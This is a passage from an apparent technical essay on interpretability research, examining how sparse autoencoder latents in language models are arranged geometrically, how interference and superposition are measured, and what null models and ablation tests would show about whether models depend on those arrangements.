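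A language model may still compute with geometry that matches co-occurrence patterns. For example, the months co-occur in a cyclic pattern, but a model might also calculate with their positions on a circle or, as the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggested, only use the circle to identify which month a prompt mentions.

A mismatch between correlations and geometry doesn't settle the question either. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all recorded co-occurrences between months, the months still formed a circle. Someone who checked only the co-occurrences between months would have wrongly concluded that correlations couldn't be responsible for the circle.

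The distinction is also less clear in a language model. In the city task, the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, but they are correlated with the answers. "North-west" is the right answer far more often when the first city is Seattle than when it is Miami. The map therefore also reflects the statistical relationship between cities and answers. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its answers are part of the same text as its inputs, and "Seattle" followed by "north-west" is both a fact about the task and a co-occurrence in the text.

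An experiment could separate the effects of correlations in the text from those of the model's computation by giving each a different order. For example, the training text could include twelve invented month names, with one cyclic order in statements about dates and another in the seasonal words around the names. Features that followed the seasonal order would point to correlations. The order needed for date arithmetic would instead point to computation, at least if the date statements were too rare to have much effect on the co-occurrence table.

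### The encoder changes which latents line up

So far the features were known. In a language model we see only latents, and the design of the autoencoder influences whether latents that fire together point the same way. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference that actually occurs between two latents as

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

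where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine of their decoder directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often they fire together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values when they do. A large cosine can matter very little. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 that fire together on one token in 100,000, with an average product of 4, have an interference of 0.00002. Two with a cosine of 0.05 that fire together on one token in 100, with an average product of 1, have 25 times as much.

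They trained several designs of autoencoder on activations from the same layer of Pythia-160M. In the most constrained version, the encoder has no bias and uses the same unit-length vectors as the decoder. It measures latent $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $d_i$. If the activation is $z_id_i+z_jd_j$, the measurement is $z_i+\rho_{ij}z_j$, which is wrong unless the two directions are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. A separate encoder avoids this problem, because its vector for latent $i$ can be at right angles to $d_j$ even when $d_i$ isn't.

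The results fit this reasoning. In the constrained autoencoders, feature pairs that often fired strongly together had cosines near or below zero. In those with a separate encoder, many such pairs had positive cosines. The language model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the autoencoder.

Li and colleagues found that latents which fire together lie close together, but they used an autoencoder with a separate encoder. With a constrained encoder, the relationship might have been much weaker or even reversed. That doesn't make the finding an artefact, because the constrained design might be hiding an arrangement that exists in the network. But the sign of the relationship depends on the autoencoder's design as well as on the language model.

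With separate encoders, positive and negative interference together came to roughly 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's energy (its average squared length), and the net amount was 15 to 25%. The combined figure isn't evidence of structure, because 40 equally strong latents with random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 110%, or less if a few latents dominated. The net amount departs from the isotropic null, which predicts about zero, but an average cosine of only about 0.01 between active latents would produce it. A slight tendency for all the directions to point the same way could therefore be enough.

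The individual pairs are more informative, because the positive cosines appear mainly among latents that fire together strongly. If all the directions shared a common component, the cosines of the other pairs would be higher too. Costa and Tolooshams caution that the sign of the interference doesn't show whether it improves the reconstruction or affects the model's behaviour.

### What would show that a model uses an arrangement

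Neither a clear plot nor an experiment that changes activations along a direction shows that the model depends on how the directions are arranged relative to one another. The plot shows that an observer can find an arrangement, and the experiment can show that the direction affects the output. In superposition, even accidental overlaps between directions affect the output.

Mendel's claim that superposition is incomplete is about this dependence. One could test for the dependence by swapping the positions of some features at one layer, retraining all the later layers, and checking whether performance recovers.

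The result would depend on how many dimensions the features occupy. Suppose we swap the vectors for the seven days of the week. If these vectors are linearly independent of one another and of everything else in the activation, a linear map can carry out any swap, and the next layer's weights can undo it exactly. The order of the days in the original space therefore made no difference to what the network could compute.

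If the days lie on a ring in a plane, only 14 of the 5,040 possible rearrangements, the rotations and reflections of the ring, are linear. After any other rearrangement, the later layers would have to learn a different way to read the days. A lasting drop in performance would show that the model had depended on their order. Comparing the calendar order with many random orders, with the model retrained for equally long on each, would give the test a null model.

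Superposition makes complete linear independence impossible, so real cases lie between these two. Real models also have several layers, and an arrangement might be useful at one layer and a leftover at the next.

### One latent, many effects

Two latents with similar decoder directions don't necessarily have similar effects on the output. Removing a latent always changes the activation along the same direction, but later layers can make the effect of that change on the output depend on the context.

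To measure how consistent these effects are, Hoang and colleagues removed one latent at a time from reconstructed activations in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They did this in up to 64 contexts per latent and compared the directions of the changes. If the average cosine between the changes was high, they counted the latent as having one consistent effect. Otherwise, they checked whether the changes fitted a few other patterns, such as lying in a low-dimensional subspace.

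They studied two groups of latents. The ones they call value-like help the model recall which country a city is in (unlike value-coding, which is about numbers). Pointer-like latents are active when the model copies a word from the prompt or follows a rule given there. The table adds up the results for three autoencoder designs and leaves out latents with too few usable contexts.

| Pattern of the effects across contexts | Value-like latents | Pointer-like latents |
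|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite or several separate directions | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern supported | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

(The pointer-like column includes latents for a translation task, which combines both roles, and counts a latent once for every task it helped with.)

Only about one in 400 value-like latents had a single consistent effect. The low number for pointer-like latents is less surprising, because a latent that helps copy words should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. It can do the same job every time without having a consistent effect on the scores.

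The model's performance depended on the pointer-like latents. Hoang and colleagues removed all the selected latents for a task at once, then compared the result with removing each of 20 random sets of the same size that fired about as often and as strongly. Removing the selected latents did more damage in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder. In one task, finding words in a prompt that indicate a label, removing nine selected latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine matched latents reduced it to 94% on average. This is a good null model because it rules out the possibility that removing any nine active latents would have done the same.

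Hoang and colleagues assigned the patterns in the table using fixed thresholds and checks on resampled contexts, without such a comparison. Removing a random direction of matching size in the same contexts might well produce diffuse effects too, or effects that share a direction because later layers respond similarly to many disturbances. Without that baseline, we can't tell how unusual 25 consistent latents are.

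It would be risky to infer what latents do from a map of their decoder directions. One could compare the cosine between two latents' decoder directions with the cosine between their average effects on the output, and shuffle the latents to see how much agreement chance would produce. This would also test Bricken and colleagues' suspicion that similar effects on the output bring directions together. Because so many latents have no consistent effect, an average may describe them poorly, and it would be better to compare the two latents' effects in the same contexts.

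The opposite mismatch can also occur. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that are causally inert because of the geometry itself, which happens when features form antipodal pairs and the encoder passes on only positive values.

### Overlaps that recur across models

On a slide for the ICLR 2026 conference, Gong and colleagues state that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". They searched Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small for pairs of latents whose directions overlap although their meanings seem unrelated, and collected 459,229 pairs. Each pair had a cosine above 0.4, descriptions with a similarity below 0.2, and a counterpart in the other model with similar descriptions.

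The isotropic null is clearly wrong here. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of the cosines were above 0.1, while random directions in 512 dimensions would give about 1%. The null would also produce essentially no cosines above 0.4 in models of this size. But if the observed cosines were roughly normal with mean zero, an autoencoder with 32,768 latents would have several thousand pairs above 0.4 just because its directions use the dimensions unevenly.

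Chance could also account for some of the recurrence. Suppose each latent has 100 latents with similar descriptions in the other model, and one pair in 1,000 overlaps strongly in that model. Each pair would then have 10,000 possible counterparts, about ten of which would overlap strongly by chance. The real numbers may be very different. Shuffling the descriptions among one model's latents and repeating the search would give an estimate of how many pairs recur by chance.

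One of Gong and colleagues' tests does have a suitable null. They sampled 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs of features and matched each with another pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. They then had a language model pick the more closely related pair. It picked the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Position is therefore related to meaning even among pairs whose descriptions look unrelated, which is evidence against exchangeable labels. If the judge recognised some connections perfectly and guessed on the rest, its score would mean that about 29% of the pairs had a recognisable connection. The other pairs might have a connection that people and models can't see, as Gong and colleagues suggest, or none. Some pairs may also seem unrelated only because an automatic description of a latent was vague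 or wrong.

A test of influence strengthened one latent of a pair and measured whether words associated with the other became more likely. In the two small models, larger cosines went with larger effects, even after controlling for the similarity of the latents' descriptions. Simple geometry predicts much of this, because adding a vector along one direction changes the reading along another by the vector's length times the cosine between the two directions. An accidental overlap would have the same effect, so this result doesn't show that the model benefits from the overlap.

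The results for larger models are more interesting, because nobody had measured the overlaps in those models. Gong and colleagues took text associated with overlapping latents in the small models and added it to the input of three larger ones. Text from strongly overlapping latents worked better than random text in all nine comparisons in their main table, which covers three kinds of target word (places, numbers and science). The average advantage was 2.5 percentage points. Text from weakly overlapping latents is a closer control, and the advantage over it was only 1.7 points, with the weakly overlapping text doing better in two of the nine comparisons. They found no clear advantage for several other kinds of target.

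The influence seems to carry over, but the effect is small and uneven. The larger models could show it without having the same geometry, since text about one subject can make words from another more likely simply because the two subjects appear together in writing.

Gong and colleagues suggest that a latent for "Beethoven" overlaps with one for frustration or suffering because texts about the composer often mention his deafness. Models trained on similar text would share an overlap like this even if it didn't help any of them.
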